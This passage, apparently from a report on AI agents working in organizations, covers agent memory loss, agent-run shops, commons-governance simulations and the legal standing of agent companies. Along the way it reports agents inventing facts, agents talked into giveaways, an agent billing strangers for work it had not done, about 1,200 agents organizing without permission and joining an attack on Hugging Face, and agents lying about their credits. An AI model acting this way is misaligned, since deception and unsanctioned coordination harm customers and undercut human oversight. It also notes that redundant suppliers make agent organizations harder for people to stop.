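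Agents check an entry only if they have a reason to doubt it, and summaries tend to remove such reasons. For example, one agent might write "probably 30 seconds" and a second might shorten it to "30 seconds". A third then copies the number into a design document, and a fourth sees it in both places and takes that as confirmation. Correcting the original note would not correct the copy. Cursor's practice of making code cite the decision it depends on would help, because an agent could follow the citation back to the source. It would help more if the source also included how the number was checked.

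### The AI Village

This kind of forgetting is easy to observe in a public experiment that the research group AI Digest has run since April 2025. Agents built on models from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer and email account (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). The organizers usually set a new goal each week, such as holding an event or selling merchandise. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. By August 2026 it had 27 agents working eight hours a day (Kozobarich, 2026, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*).

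After every 40 actions, an agent adds notes to its memory file and starts a new session with that file in its prompt. When the file grows too long, the agent rewrites it, and the organizers require the new version to be reasonably long so that the agent doesn't discard almost everything. Agents still lose useful facts. Binksmith mentions that an agent may drop its Twitter account from memory and never post again.

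Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, reports that an agent's memory may include the claim that it verified a result but not what it checked or what it was unsure about. During a session, the agent can compare such a claim with its log of recent actions, but after several summaries only the conclusion remains. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle". Some agents have filled the gaps with plausible inventions, which other agents can then document and base decisions on.

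The agents responded by writing a great deal down, including handover notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons. But they didn't direct new agents to the guides, and they rediscovered lessons already on the lists. Even with a tool for searching the Village's history, they didn't routinely consult the record. In the formula above, *r* was high and *f* was low. Kozobarich notes a similar result from TerraLingua, a simulated world in which written artifacts stabilized knowledge only when later agents reused them. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, the agents' projects after 434 days included an external memory system for Claude Opus 4.6, though the agent would still have to consult it.

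The Village is not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how often agents forget or which remedy works best. The surrounding software might also cause the forgetting. To check this, the organizers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in different software for four months and noticed no major difference in competence, but they didn't measure memory separately.

The Village has replaced members and kept going for well over a year. It provides little evidence about whether agents can keep a purpose, because people change the goal every week or so and send a few messages to steer the work. It also depends on AI Digest, a charity that accepts donations. Computation and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month when the Village had about 15 agents working four hours a day.

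### Replacing the model

When an AI company shuts down a model, the Village agent that runs on it may leave, and newly released models join as new agents. A business usually can't let a role disappear, so it keeps the files and puts another model in the role.

Most human workforces change gradually. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, the rest can show newcomers how things work. When a developer withdraws a model, an operator that relied on it alone may have to replace every instance on the same day. The files remain, but no instance that has practised the routines is left to notice a missed step, such as a phone call to a customer. The operator can make the change more gradual by running both models side by side for a few weeks. It can also choose a model with downloadable weights, which it can keep running after the developer stops supporting it.

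A new model may also need different routines. In the Village, Gemini agents receive extra reminders, including one never to use more than one tool at a time. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it works through text commands and sometimes asks other agents for help with graphical programs. It couldn't follow an instruction in its handover notes to check a screenshot.

A newer model may not do a given job better. In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Its successor averaged $9,235 over six runs, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The difference is smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5, so it may be due to chance.

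Hannan and Freeman's theory suggests treating a change of model as a change in core technology, which temporarily raises an organization's risk of failure even when the new technology is better. But operators of agents can test the new model on last month's tasks and compare its results with the old model's before switching, whereas a firm can't try out a complete replacement for its human staff.

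### Shops run by agents

Agents have also run real shops, where a forgotten order or policy costs money. In Anthropic's San Francisco office, an agent named Claudius sells snacks and other goods to employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs later moved Claudius to Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5, and by December 2025 loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. By then the shop had also expanded to New York and London.

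The role and the business survived two changes of model. As the models improved, Claudius also gained a customer database, better web search and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's staff also grew tired of pressing for discounts. The effects of these changes can't be separated.

Anthropic counted procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. As a result, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Anthropic compared such procedures to "institutional memory". They resemble Nelson and Winter's routines, except that people wrote them and Claudius was prompted to follow them, so it didn't have to remember to look them up.

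A manager agent called Seymour Cash was less useful. After its introduction, discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic was not surprised, because the manager and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

Claudius also had trouble keeping track of who was in charge. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius ended up announcing that a different employee was the new chief executive, and the shop recovered only because the organizers restored Seymour to the job. A machine that Wall Street Journal reporters tested did worse. It went bankrupt after they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*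 (2026) recalls.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that for months Luna only issued warnings and arranged training. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

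The policy had stayed in Luna's memory the whole time, but Luna failed to retrieve it. Luna also kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it, an error that one reliable note might have prevented. The clerk, Felix Carson, sometimes ignored instructions that would have left the shop floor unattended. He told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. Some of the shop's continuity therefore comes from Carson and his colleagues, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Slashdot reports that the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September.

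The other business is a Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the limited context window was the cause, because Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of it. An inventory system that always displays current stock, like the one Claudius received, could address this without improving the model's memory. Within about a month, the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700.

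By November, the café still wasn't profitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that Mona's computation often cost at least as much as the day's revenue. With so few customers, better memory alone would not make the café profitable.

### Starting from nothing

In December 2026, Andon Labs published a test of newly founded businesses, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Their products included funeral programmes and calls from Santa Claus. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

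| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra lost the least because it spent little and turned customers away. All 12 sales came through Google advertisements, so the businesses had to pay to attract every customer. Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks into sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. The total loss of $2,742 leaves out the cost of computation.

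The 77-hour test provides little evidence about durability, because many human businesses lose money in their first three days and the test was too short for forgetting to matter much. It does show one part of Stinchcombe's problem that copying won't solve. A new agent business can copy another's instructions, tools and procedures, so its members don't have to invent their roles, but it can't copy customers' trust.

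An earlier test also showed that agents could stop working without anyone dismissing them. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, and almost all chose to sleep for most of that time. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, though the researchers immediately cancelled the invoices. Computation cost about $2,800, more than the agents' combined starting capital of $2,100.

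### An organization nobody planned

People founded all these businesses, but in July 2026 agents being tested at OpenAI organized themselves without permission, and many joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents took part in this cooperation. One made itself a coordinator and assigned tasks to others, which often delegated parts of their work. The agents invented norms for sharing resources, including "HOLD" and "VETO", but still sometimes came into conflict. Activity in the attack fell sharply after many runs ended, including those of all its known central coordinators. The investigators also attribute the fall to a lack of useful results, so it doesn't show that the group couldn't replace its leaders. The investigators relied heavily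 on AI agents to analyse the evidence and caught several of those agents' errors only after some time.

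## What agent populations did under their own rules

The agents in the OpenAI incident invented norms such as "HOLD" while working on something else. Other researchers have set up populations of agents to see whether they can govern themselves. To do this, a group has to propose a rule, adopt it, apply it, and revise it when it stops working. A group may never think of the rule it needs. It may also vote the rule down, ignore it after adopting it, or keep it too long.

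### Ostrom's conditions

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize with Williamson, studied how fishers, herders and farmers manage a commons, a resource that many people share and can destroy by overusing it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described groups that had managed a commons for generations under their own rules, though many economists had expected every commons to need either a private owner or government control. She listed eight conditions that these groups tended to meet. Groups that fail tend to violate these conditions, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The examples below apply the conditions to agents that share a computing budget.

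| Condition | Example |
| :- | :- |
| Clear boundaries | A list states which agents may draw on the budget |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits tighten when the budget shrinks |
| Members can change the rules | The agents that use the budget vote on the limits |
| Monitoring | Every agent can read the usage log |
| Graduated sanctions | A first breach brings a warning and a fifth a suspension |
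| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A third agent rules on a disputed charge within minutes |
| Freedom to organize | The operator doesn't override the agents' rules |
| Nested layers | Each team governs its share, and the teams jointly govern the total |

*From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies the list to AI, also requires monitors to answer to those who use the resource. The dishonest host that kept the only log in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town failed this condition.

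Ostrom found these conditions among people, who remember a punishment and usually expect to keep living beside the same neighbours. Some agents remember nothing between tasks, so *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, uses sanctions on them mainly to contain damage, for example by slowing them down.

### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, simulated Ostrom's subject in GovSim. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, indefinitely.

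A small excess empties the lake quickly. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10, the group takes 60, and the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. Another 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. Each agent catches 120 tons in a year if everyone keeps to the limit, but an average of only 20 if the group empties the lake in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues also simulated a pasture and a polluted river, using the same arithmetic as the fishery, and ran every model five times in each setting. Their detailed results cover 16 models, which gives 48 combinations of model and setting. In 38 of these, no run lasted the full 12 months. Only GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted the full 12 months in all five runs, and only in the fishery. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

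Many groups failed before they had any rule, because the agents didn't work out how their catches would affect the lake. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the amount above which the resource would shrink, groups survived about four months longer on average. Claude 3 Haiku, which had never lasted the year in the fishery, always did so with the added sentence. The sentence gave the agents both a suitable limit and a reason for it, so they no longer had to find the rule themselves.

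Piatti and colleagues also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to agree on a fishing limit, then added a fifth. The newcomer was told to care only about its own profit and didn't know what the others had agreed. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent. In one successful run, the original four persuaded the newcomer to fish less. A greedy newcomer is a harsher test than an ordinary replacement, but the result suggests that a norm is fragile if it exists only in the group's memory and nobody can enforce it.

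Overuse also occurs outside simulated fisheries. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes self-defeating overuse by four agents that shared a renewable store of electricity.

### Elected leaders

GovSim's agents could agree on a limit, but they had no procedure for choosing between proposals. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections. The main version runs for up to six rounds. In each round, four of the eight agents stand as candidates and each drafts a plan for the lake. The other four vote, and the candidate with the most votes leads. Only the leader sees the true catches, which it reports to the group. The leader's plan isn't binding, because each agent still chooses its own catch in private.

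The researchers gave the candidates different values. A prosocial leader tries to maximize the group's reward, while a competitive one wants to come out ahead of the others. These are the results for GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful:

| Leadership | Group's total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, average of all types | 167 | 3.8 |
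| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |

Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elections caught 55 percent more than leaderless ones and survived more than twice as long. Compared with groups that had a fixed leader, they caught 17 percent more and survived 35 percent longer.

Groups with a fixed prosocial leader often did better than groups that held elections, so an operator who can recognize a good leader might appoint one. Voting is more useful when nobody knows the candidates' values in advance. The voters were fairly good at judging them and often gave no votes to candidates with competitive values.

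The comparison with leaderless groups probably overstates the effect of elections. Leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents, whereas in eight-agent groups with elections, half the members had been given values of their own. In groups with one candidate of each type, the altruistic candidate took 4.7 units per round and the competitive one 11.5, whether or not they were in office. Some of the difference may therefore come from the groups' membership rather than from elections. Running the same eight agents without a vote would separate the two effects.

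### Laws written as programs

Rehm let agents make binding laws. After each round of fishing, an agent can propose a law as a short Python program that caps catches, imposes penalties, moves savings between agents or removes a member. Software tests the program on a copy of the simulated world, and the agents vote. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. The agents can still fail to propose or pass a good law, but they can't ignore one that is in force.

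Rehm used three lakes to compare groups that could make laws with groups that could not. Each agent needed seven units a round, so five agents needed 35. A group counted as surviving intact if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it voted members out.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
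| Shrinking | 32.5 by the end | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | 28 by the end | 0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. On the plentiful lake, 30 groups with laws survived intact, compared with 21 groups without laws. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it is only suggestive.

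On the smallest lake, four agents would need 28 units, exactly what a full lake could supply, so removing one member early could have saved the rest. The agents often proposed removals but rarely passed them. Across all three lakes, 35 percent of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6 percent of removals whose preview named the victim. On the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 bills with named victims would have removed at least two agents, more than necessary, and often the bill's author was among them. Only one of the 91 passed, in the only group there that survived intact.

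Rehm then tried three changes on the smallest lake. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised intact survival to 15 percent, although this could be chance. Giving agents more time to reason raised it to 27.5 percent, always by removing members. A treasury of 100 units raised it by the same amount, mostly by supporting everyone. With a full lake, the group falls seven units short each round, so 100 units would cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. But the agents had to pass a law to spend the money, and only 10 of the 40 groups kept all five members alive to the end. The treasury was also a gift, so even these groups would not pass the fourth test of durability.

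### Five worlds of ten agents

Agents in GovSim can do little except fish and talk. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 places and 120 tools, where agents can write articles, do research, trade, fight and govern. The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with the same ten roles, rules and starting resources. Four copies each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

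An agent's energy falls constantly, and recharging costs credits. Agents earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero or the others vote to remove it. The town starts with a five-article constitution. If 70 percent of the agents agree, they can amend it, create tools, or add and remove members.

| World | Survivors | Votes in favour | Articles added |
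| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Between 55% and 85% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | About 55% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | High, on few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes | 0 |

Fortune (2026) reports only two crimes in the GPT-5-mini world, which ended after seven days. Its agents submitted proposals but never voted on them. Agents can die only by a vote or by running out of energy, so all ten must have run out of energy. Every agent in the Grok world died within four days, amid fights, thefts and arson. Every agent in the Gemini world survived despite 683 crimes, so a population can survive without much order. The Gemini agents also disagreed with one another, rejecting 27 percent of 26 proposals, according to Gizmodo.

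In the Claude world, agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive members and a requirement that public claims be testable. Over the whole run, they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. Akkil and colleagues regard any approval rate above 85 percent as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may have contributed to the high rate in this world. A proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its author in supporting it, so later opponents may have had no chance to vote. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal is consistent with this. It is therefore unclear from the high rate whether the agents agreed, deferred to each other or stopped paying attention.

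No agent in the Claude world punched anyone, stole or committed arson, but agents were sometimes dishonest, even though the rules prohibited deception from the start. In 18 messages, agents asked for help and claimed to have no credits when the ledger showed that they had some. This was more than in any other world, but the messages came from only a few episodes because an agent often sent the same plea to several others.

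No world added a member, so none passed the replacement test. The Claude and Gemini worlds had no deaths, so they had no vacancies to fill. In the mixed world, the survivors approved a proposal to create an agent called Lux, adopted a protocol for welcoming it, and published a letter to it. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The platform may be partly at fault, since a separate administrator agent was responsible for carrying out approved proposals.

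Akkil and colleagues report one representative run of each world. They repeated the runs and saw the same broad outcomes, but they don't report how much the numbers varied. Ten agents is a small population, and the models were mostly cheap versions that newer ones have since replaced. The prompts listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, while calling violence criminal. Every world used this wording, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them, but it may have raised the number of crimes. All the researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and sells AI agents to businesses. Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026) reports that a second season was under way in July.

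### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had a far larger population. People can't post there directly, but they can set up agents that do. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. It counts 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of economic matters, or about one of each for every five posts and comments. Agents also founded a religion, Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a lobster god.

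Zhang and colleagues describe this as the emergence of an agent society, but they identified governance and economies by searching for keywords. A post that complains about governance counts as much as one that announces a rule. The pattern of interaction suggests that few institutions were at work:

- Only 4.1 percent of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions.
- Almost 89 percent of comments replied to the original post and not to another comment.
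- Some 47 percent of the site's communities went quiet within an hour of their creation.

The number of independent agents is also unclear. About 14 percent showed signs of coordination, such as similar names or duplicate posts, so one person may have run several of them. One operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names to create units of a digital token. Activity peaked during business hours in Europe and North America, which suggests that people were often directing the agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) likewise concludes that Moltbook's agents carry out people's instructions, though they respond to each other without further prompting.

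Moltbook kept growing, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million registered agents. But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that most posts were not conversations, and that only 3.6 percent of agents took part in both the token trade and discussion.

### Telling a working rule from talk

Ostrom distinguished the rules a group uses from those it has only written down. This distinction matters even more for agents because they produce text so easily. A population can generate a constitution, a court and a founding myth in an afternoon without any agent changing its behavior.

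| Step | What talk alone can produce | What would show a working rule |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Proposal | A post calls for a tax on inactive agents | The tax would cost some agents credits |
| Adoption | Agents vote for it | Agents that expect to lose by it accept the result |
| Application | An agent announces that another owes the tax | The ledger shows the payment |
| Revision | An agent declares the tax outdated | The group changes the rate, and payments change |

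Behaviour that matches a rule is only weak evidence that the rule caused it. Most Claude agents would probably avoid violence in any setting, so they might have done so without a constitution. A researcher could test this by running the same population with and without the rule, as Rehm did with the power to make laws. A researcher could also replace the agents that wrote the rule and see whether their successors still apply it when doing so leaves them worse off.

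Akkil and colleagues counted new constitutional articles but did not measure whether agents obeyed them. They released their logs, so others could check whether the tax on inactive agents ever took credits from anyone. Moltbook would be harder to study this way because the people who configure its agents could also be enforcing or breaking the rules.

### The model, the rules and the mix

Four of the worlds in Emergence World differed only in their model, so the model probably explains most of the difference between ten survivors and none. The model also affects how much a population gains from better rules. On Rehm's plentiful lake, the power to make laws improved intact survival for five of the eight models and reduced it for one, Mistral Small 4. With five runs per model, some of these differences may be due to chance.

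Rules made the most difference where the problem was easy to solve. On the plentiful lake, agents only had to limit their catches. The smallest lake had too few fish, and a procedure for making laws did not change that, so agents there had to draw on a reserve they might not have or vote to remove someone.

The mixed world gives some evidence that agents also behave differently when they are placed with other models. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke a rule against violence, theft or arson.

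| Model | Among its own copies | In the mixed world |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's rate fell by about 90%. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained the Grok agents. Fights among Grok agents often began when one retaliated against another, so having fewer of them in town may have been enough to stop the retaliation.

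The Claude figure comes from three actions by one agent, Kade. In the Claude world, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Most people would find Kade's response understandable, but a safety test with only Claude agents would not have revealed it.

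These comparisons involve only two or three agents per model, and agents on the same model varied. Flora, a Gemini agent, broke a rule in 7.8 percent of its actions, while another Gemini agent did so in 0.6 percent. The two also had different roles, so the mixed world can't separate the effect of an agent's role from the effect of the agents around it. Repeating the run with the models swapped between roles would help.

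## Legal standing, resources and human oversight

Emergence World gave its agents a town, credits and the software that carried out their decisions. An organization outside a simulation has to get what it needs from banks, suppliers and courts, which will want to know who owns its property and who pays if it breaks a contract.

### How a company holds property

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners, so the company can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It also has perpetual succession, meaning that it continues to exist when its owners die or sell their shares. The Ford Motor Company, for example, still owned its factories after Henry Ford died.

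Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, asked which of a company's legal features people could not create by contract. They argued that a firm needs managers with the authority to commit it and a pool of assets that its creditors can claim if it fails to perform. The law's essential contribution is to shield that pool from the personal creditors of the firm's owners. Without such a law, the owners would have to get everyone who lends them money to agree to this. They considered limited liability, which protects the owners' own property from the firm's creditors, much less important.

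Suppose two people own equal shares of a business run by agents. It is worth 100,000 dollars as a working business but only 60,000 if someone sells off its parts, and it owes its suppliers 30,000. One owner then goes bankrupt because of personal debts.

| Protection | What happens |
| :- | :- |
| None | The owner's creditors compete with the suppliers for the owner's share of the assets |
| Suppliers come first | The suppliers get their 30,000, but the owner's creditors can force a sale that leaves 30,000 for the owners instead of 70,000 |
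| Suppliers come first and nobody can force a sale | The creditors take over the bankrupt owner's shares, and the business continues |

A simple partnership offers the second kind of protection, and a corporation offers the third. Shielding also makes credit cheaper, because suppliers don't have to investigate the owners. In one of Hansmann and Kraakman's examples, a company owns both hotels and oil refineries. A firm that supplies linen to the hotels can judge the hotel business but knows little about oil, so it will offer better terms if the hotels are a separate company. Someone who runs many agent businesses could separate them for the same reason. But an owner could move assets out of a failing company before its creditors can claim them.

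### What others can withdraw

Shielding protects only what an organization already owns, but an organization of agents also depends on things it usually rents or receives from others.

| Resource | Who can withdraw it | Possible substitute |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Computation | The cloud provider | A second provider, or its own machines |
| A model | The developer | A model with downloadable weights |
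| Accounts | Email, sales and payment platforms | Accounts on rival platforms |
| Money | Customers, donors and banks | Savings, or a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Contracts | Partners that refuse to deal with it, and courts that refuse to enforce its agreements | Software that releases payments automatically |

Bayern (2014) argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that Bitcoin lets software do business for itself, without a bank or an existing person behind it. But the software still has to run on a machine that somebody owns. TradeBytes (2026) reports one company's claim that its agent, Manfred, had formed its own corporation and held a cryptocurrency wallet and an insured US bank account. Even if the claim is true, the bank could close the account.

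If each of the five resources comes from one supplier, and each supplier has a 95 percent chance of continuing for another year, the organization has a 77 percent chance of keeping all five (0.95⁵). With two independent suppliers for each resource, the chance rises to almost 99 percent. But the backup suppliers also make the organization harder for people to stop, because halting it requires both suppliers of the same resource to withdraw instead of just one. Passing the fourth test of durability, securing resources, can therefore weaken human control.

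Suppliers are not dependable overseers. A cloud provider will detect an unpaid bill sooner than a customer's harmful plan, and it loses revenue when it cuts off a paying customer. A court could give the provider a stronger reason to act. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) suggests that if AI systems had legal status, judges might bar those that break the law from using computation.

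### Two ways to assign responsibility

A court needs someone to hold responsible. People have birth records and identity numbers, and companies register with a state. Hadfield and Koh point out that no comparable system exists for AI agents, and they describe two ways to build one.

The simpler approach is to register every agent that makes contracts to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. But the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. A person represented by a human agent is usually bound only by acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Telling an AI agent to "go make $1 million" sets few limits on its authority, and users may lack the technical means to set better ones.

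The alternative is to give agents a legal status like a corporation's, so that others can sue them directly. Each agent would then need assets that a court could seize. Those assets would limit deterrence as well as compensation, because a court can't take more than the agent owns.

Delaware, where many American companies register, is considering a version of the corporate route. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), the state's Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai proposed an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in which an agent would run the business. They argued that prohibition would fail and that a legal identity would give courts a "defined target" for damages.

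According to The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, each artificial intelligence company (AIC) would still have a person or an ordinary company as its only member. The member's protection from liability would be conditional. The agent's signature would bind the AIC only if a compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. A trading partner could be in a weak position because that proof would be in the AIC's own records. Norm Ai, which sells AI for compliance work, helped draft the proposal and might benefit from the proof requirement.

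At first, AICs would operate only in a supervised trial. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that they would need a minimum amount of capital and would have to tell trading partners what they are. They would not be allowed to do any banking. Regulators could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it, and the trial would end after 30 months unless lawmakers extended it.

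The AIC was still only a proposal on 19 November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). A state representative told Spotlight Delaware that lawmakers would not consider it until the following year. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about it in October.

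### A company without members

Existing law may already allow more than Delaware proposes. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how a program could control a limited liability company (LLC), a form of company whose founders can largely write its internal rules. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the program's decisions, and transfers the program and its equipment to the company. Finally, the founder resigns, leaving the company with no members.

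The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that an LLC can't continue after its last member leaves. New York law, for example, defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override a statute's operative rules, and that New York's rules let an LLC exist for a time without members. This reply is more convincing for Virginia, whose law set no default deadline for finding a new member, than for New York, where the deadline suggests that lawmakers meant the period without members to be temporary.

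Bayern also describes methods in which the company still formally has members. Two LLCs can own each other. Or a founder can recruit 1,000 strangers, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. At most 980 could then vote in favour, so the members could never overrule the program. One permissive state might be enough for these methods to work, since other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it is registered.

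The company would still have to obey regulations, and a state could try to dissolve it. It would also need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit loses by default. Even so, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki thought human survival might depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

If a company has no owners, its assets can't be seized by an owner's creditors. But it also lacks an owner who loses money when the work is bad, and Alchian and Demsetz relied on such an owner to monitor the work.

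### Laws against AI personhood

AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, and lawmakers in some states want to keep it that way. AI Frontiers counted 12 states where lawmakers had introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Tennessee's passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

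Newer bills are more detailed. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* excludes AI from the definition of a person and declares it non-sentient. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that the Kentucky proposal would also prevent anyone from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

The enacted bans on AI personhood change little for now. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI systems as persons in the future. They don't address whether an agent may run a company, which is already a legal person, so Bayern's method might still work in a state with such a ban. Some newer bills come closer to preventing it because they would bar AI from corporate office.

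AI Frontiers considers the bans premature and cites an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that agents with property and contracts would be easier to hold accountable. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, instead expect companies run only by machines to disempower humans step by step, and they want a natural person to keep control of every AI system. The dispute depends partly on whether the risk of losing its assets changes an agent's behaviour. The sanctions in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town were too weak to settle that question.

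### Doing the work and answering for it

Agents can take over a task even when the law doesn't let them take over responsibility for it. *Redrawing the AI Map* distinguishes the "interface boundary", where users request and route work, from the "accountability boundary", where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result, signs it and defends it later. An outside agent can move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary.

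*Redrawing the AI Map* proposes that a company can buy a whole service from a supplier when the result costs little to check and a contract can transfer responsibility for it. Reading the totals off invoices meets both conditions. If checking is expensive or responsibility can't be transferred, the company should keep control of the evidence and the approval. Medicine is an example of work where the law limits who can take responsibility. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, Delaware law has barred nonhuman entities from holding a nurse's or physician's licence since April 2026. An agent there might prepare most of a diagnosis, but it can't be the licensed physician who answers for it. The theory is plausible, but the paper supports it with illustrations, not data.

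People also struggle to take responsibility for agents when nobody knows which rules the agents follow. A manager might write in a prompt that an agent may approve refunds below 50 dollars. After a year, the company could have hundreds of such instructions without owners, version history or tests. *Redrawing the AI Map* calls the work of finding and reconciling them "rule debt". The attendance policy that Luna wrote and then lost track of is a small example.

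### From one model to an organization

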